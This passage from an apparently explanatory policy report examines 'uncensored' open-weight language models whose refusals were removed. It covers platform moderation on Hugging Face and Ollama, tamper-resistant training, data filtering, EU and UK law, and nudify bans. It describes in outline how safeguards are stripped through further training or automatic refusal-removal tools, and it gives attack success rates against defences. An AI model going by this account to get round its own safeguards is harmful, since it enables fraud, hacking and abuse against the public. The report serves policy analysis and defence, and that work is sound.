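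Asking a website to remove the files is much cheaper. In March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice over a program that helped people download the leaked weights of its first Llama model. Websites have a strong reason to comply with such notices, because US law can protect them from liability if they do. Meta also takes reports of policy violations and unlicensed use of Llama by email. A developer that released its model under Apache 2.0 has no similar grounds to complain about an altered copy that includes the notices the licence requires. Mistral used that licence for the model behind Venice's uncensored default, so it probably can't object to Venice, the best-known commercial product of this kind.

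### Rules and removals on Hugging Face and Ollama

Hugging Face can remove a model even if the model's licence allows the alteration. Its rules developed partly in response to GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber trained on posts from an abusive message board and uploaded in 2022. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive criticised the experiment but was willing to keep the model online with stronger warnings and without the feature for trying it in a browser. The company later blocked downloads as well. It had no content policy for such a case at the time. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) introduced a fuller policy in June 2023.

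Hugging Face's policy now bans content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the extract in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The extract doesn't mention removing refusals, which may explain why Hugging Face took down a modified GLM-5.3 marketed for cyberattacks but left thousands of general "uncensored" models online. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* takes the stricter view that uploading an uncensored model is itself a violation.

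Hugging Face could adopt the stricter view with few changes to its content policy. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that users must take steps to reduce the risk before uploading anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals arguably increases that risk. According to ConductAtlas, another clause lets the company act case by case against content outside its listed categories.

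In practice, Hugging Face relies on users to report problems. Reporting a repository opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. This lets the publisher answer the complaint publicly, but it may discourage people who don't want an argument with the model's fans.

The best evidence on enforcement concerns tools for making sexual images of real people, which Hugging Face clearly forbids. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company removed only some of the models the reporter sent it. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined popular image-editing apps on the site and found signs of output checks in only 3 per cent of cases. A ban on modified language models would probably achieve little if Hugging Face enforced it in the same way.

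Automatic checks are feasible. AI Forensics built a prototype that tests apps on Hugging Face and identifies those that will undress a person in a photo. Language models take longer to test, but Hugging Face could start with new uploads whose names suggest that refusals have been removed. ThreatDown counted 822 such uploads in April 2026, the peak month. If each took ten minutes to install, one computer would need 137 hours, or less than six days, to install them all, plus the time to ask the test questions. Deciding what to do with a model that fails is harder, since researchers and novelists may have good reasons to use it.

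A model removed from one site can also reappear on another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. Users had already organised to archive them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found the models re-uploaded to Hugging Face. According to NPR, the US public radio network, the developer of the free tool that automatically removes refusals is working to keep the tool available in case sites like Hugging Face take down models made with it.

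It is unclear whether Hugging Face has ever acted against a large redistributor. The second-largest redistributor in 10a Labs's study disappeared, but 10a Labs gives no reason, and the owner may have deleted the account. About three-quarters of the account's models were modified, which could have attracted complaints. But the largest redistributor had a higher share of modified models and made three times as many copies, and 10a Labs doesn't report any action against it.

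A broad rule against redistributors would mostly affect people who repackage ordinary models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes these repackagers as a new layer between developers and users. One community that repackages models accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models published in the year to August 2025. Any rule would have to target particular files rather than redistribution in general.

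Ollama, the program and model library that many of the GitHub applications use, has looser rules. Ollama's *Terms of Service* (2026) require lawful use, forbid transmitting harmful content, and provide for removing material that infringes copyright, but they contain no specific rule on modified models. A model's licence can have little effect in the library. An older copy of one library page shows that Ollama offered an "uncensored" Llama 2 with Meta's use policy attached, although the model had been altered to stop refusing the uses that the policy forbids. Users had downloaded it about 168,000 times.

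Nvidia could change Hugging Face's approach. In September 2026, it agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and said it would keep the platform open (Taha, 2026, *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal*). Nvidia has more money for moderation than Hugging Face does, but it also sells the chips that people use to run these models, so it benefits when the models are easy to get.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

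If licences and removals can't keep modified models out of circulation, developers can try to make the original harder to misuse. One way is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model can produce much less dangerous information even without its safeguards. Refusal training alone leaves that information in the model, and someone who undoes the training can recover it.

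NPR describes early evidence that filtering training data works as a safeguard against biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on dangerous biology. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

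Filtering is much less useful against the products that most wrapper sellers advertise. Writing a phishing email takes the same skill as writing a genuine message from a bank, and malware uses ordinary programming techniques. A developer that removed everything useful to a fraudster or hacker from the training data would end up with a model that writes and codes badly. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't help with models that are already public.

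Other researchers train a model so that later changes do less damage to its refusals. During training, some simulate attempts to remove the refusals, so that the model learns to refuse anyway. Others spread the refusal behaviour more widely through the model's answers. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews this work. In one study, such training cut the success rate of an attack on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 53 to 10 per cent. In another, the refusal rate fell by at most 10 per cent after an attack, compared with 70 to 80 per cent for ordinary models.

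These results depend heavily on the attack. Young also cites a test of defences against retraining in which a different kind of attack, allowed 96 attempts, succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without any defence. A developer has to choose its defence before release, while attackers can study the weights for years and need to publish only one successful copy. Most of these experiments also used small models. In Young's own comparison, removing refusals was not consistently harder in newer models than in older ones.

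Hadley (2026) writes in *Guardrails Under Test* that no developer of open-weight models has convincingly demonstrated in public a lasting way to prevent safeguard removal. Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, wants developers to try removing their own safeguards before release and publish the results. He knows of no major release that has come with such a test. Attackers would learn from a published failure that the safeguards were weak, but they could find that out themselves within days.

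Lasting refusals also help only if the original model refuses. Hadley's organisation put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused outright in only 57 per cent of cases. They answered 17 per cent of requests that stated a wish to cause harm and 42 per cent of those that claimed to be for research. Two modified models in the group answered far more, 89 and 100 per cent of requests, but unmodified models often helped too.

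Companies that host very large models for customers have a chance to intervene. Hadley discusses a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which even at four bits each would take up 1.4 terabytes and require 18 specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own such equipment, so a seller would normally rent it. Hadley wants the companies that provide it to check customers who run modified models at scale. This would be easier than finding everyone who runs a small model on a laptop, but it depends on hosts in every country taking part, and smaller models will gradually gain the same abilities.

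### EU duties on people who modify models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Someone who modifies another company's model can also become a provider, but only if the modification uses enough computing. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations, the amount that normally makes a model general-purpose, or one-third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models.

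Removing refusals falls far below this line. A standard estimate of the computing used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of a small Llama 3 model, takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. Training the model further on 10 million tokens of examples in which it complies takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. Suppressing refusals without further training is also far below the threshold.

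The threshold measures how much work went into a change, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. This suits its main purpose, because the Commission did not want every company that adapts a model to write the same documents as the original developer. But it also means people who remove refusals almost never take on the duties of a model provider.

Someone who altered a model enough to count as its provider under EU law would still not have to keep its refusals. Most providers have to document their model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Only providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The original developer has that duty even if it releases the weights, and the EU's voluntary code of practice asks for safeguards that can withstand attacks, including further training. EU law therefore puts more pressure on the company that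 publishes a powerful model than on the person who alters it.

A company that sells a chatbot built on a modified model has separate duties. For example, it generally has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine. Disclosing this is easy for a service like Venice and doesn't limit what the chatbot will answer.

### Criminal law on selling tools for fraud and hacking

Some countries punish people for supplying criminal tools even before anyone uses them. In Britain, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, including a computer program or data, knowing it is designed or adapted for fraud or intending it to help with fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The Computer Misuse Act has a similar offence for hacking tools, which covers a supplier who believes a tool is likely to be used for a crime. EU countries must punish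 the intentional supply of programs designed or adapted primarily for certain hacking offences.

These laws seem to fit a seller who advertises a chatbot for phishing or ransomware, whatever model it runs on, because the advertisement is evidence of the seller's purpose. They fit the publisher of a modified general-purpose model much less well, because prosecutors would have to prove what that person knew or intended. For example, a redistributor who automatically compresses thousands of models may not have looked at any particular one.

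The United States has no general federal offence of supplying hacking software, but prosecutors can charge sellers with conspiracy or with helping their customers commit crimes. Taylor Huddleston sold a remote access program called NanoCore on Hack Forums, the site where WormGPT later appeared. He had presented it as a legitimate tool, but in 2017 he pleaded guilty to helping buyers break into computers, and a court sentenced him to 33 months in prison. The case suggests that calling a product a tool for ethical hacking, as Xanthorox's disclaimer does, gives a seller limited protection if other evidence shows that the seller intended to help criminals.

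In most cases the main obstacle is finding the seller, not a suitable offence. Researchers know most of the later WormGPT sellers only by pseudonym, and police have to divide limited time between them and criminals with known victims. The exception is selling "uncensored" answers to the general public, since neither British nor American law has a general ban on chatbots that don't refuse requests.

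### Bans on "nudify" tools

Laws against "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, come closest to a ban on AI products without safeguards. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to add such a ban to the AI Act, to apply from 2 December. It covers AI systems intended for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images.

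The second part of the ban matters most for modified models, because it makes missing safeguards an offence under the Act even if the seller never advertised the forbidden use. AI Forensics tested nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face, and seven produced a topless version of an artificial photograph after one simple request. These were general editing models, so a ban limited to tools advertised for undressing people would have missed them. But the rule applies to AI systems, such as apps, and is less certain to cover someone who only uploads weights.

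Britain is targeting tools based on their purpose. In December 2025, the government announced that it would ban creating and supplying nudification tools. It had already proposed making it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024 under existing law on unfair business practices, and some of the sites have since closed or stopped serving California.

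Legislators would find it harder to ban language models without refusals than to ban nudify tools. A nudify tool has one main function and an identifiable victim, and almost nobody has a legitimate need for it. A language model without refusals can write a crime novel, test a company's security or plan a fraud. A law could require sellers to take reasonable measures against a few narrow harms, such as help with biological weapons, without restricting most of those uses. A duty to refuse everything that mainstream chatbots refuse would turn the policies of a few AI companies into law, although those policies differ and often change.

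### American rules on frontier models

American AI rules mostly concern the companies that build the most advanced models. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a pre-release review of such models, but Hadley notes that the review is voluntary and focuses on advanced hacking abilities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The person in the earlier example, who trained a small model further, used about 200 million times fewer operations than that.

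Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by early December 2026, and the main bills target developers. A rule requiring government approval before an advanced model is released could affect people who modify models indirectly, by keeping some weights from becoming public. It would apply to them directly only if it treated an altered copy as a new model. Regulators would then have to decide which of the hundreds of modified models published each month were powerful enough to review.
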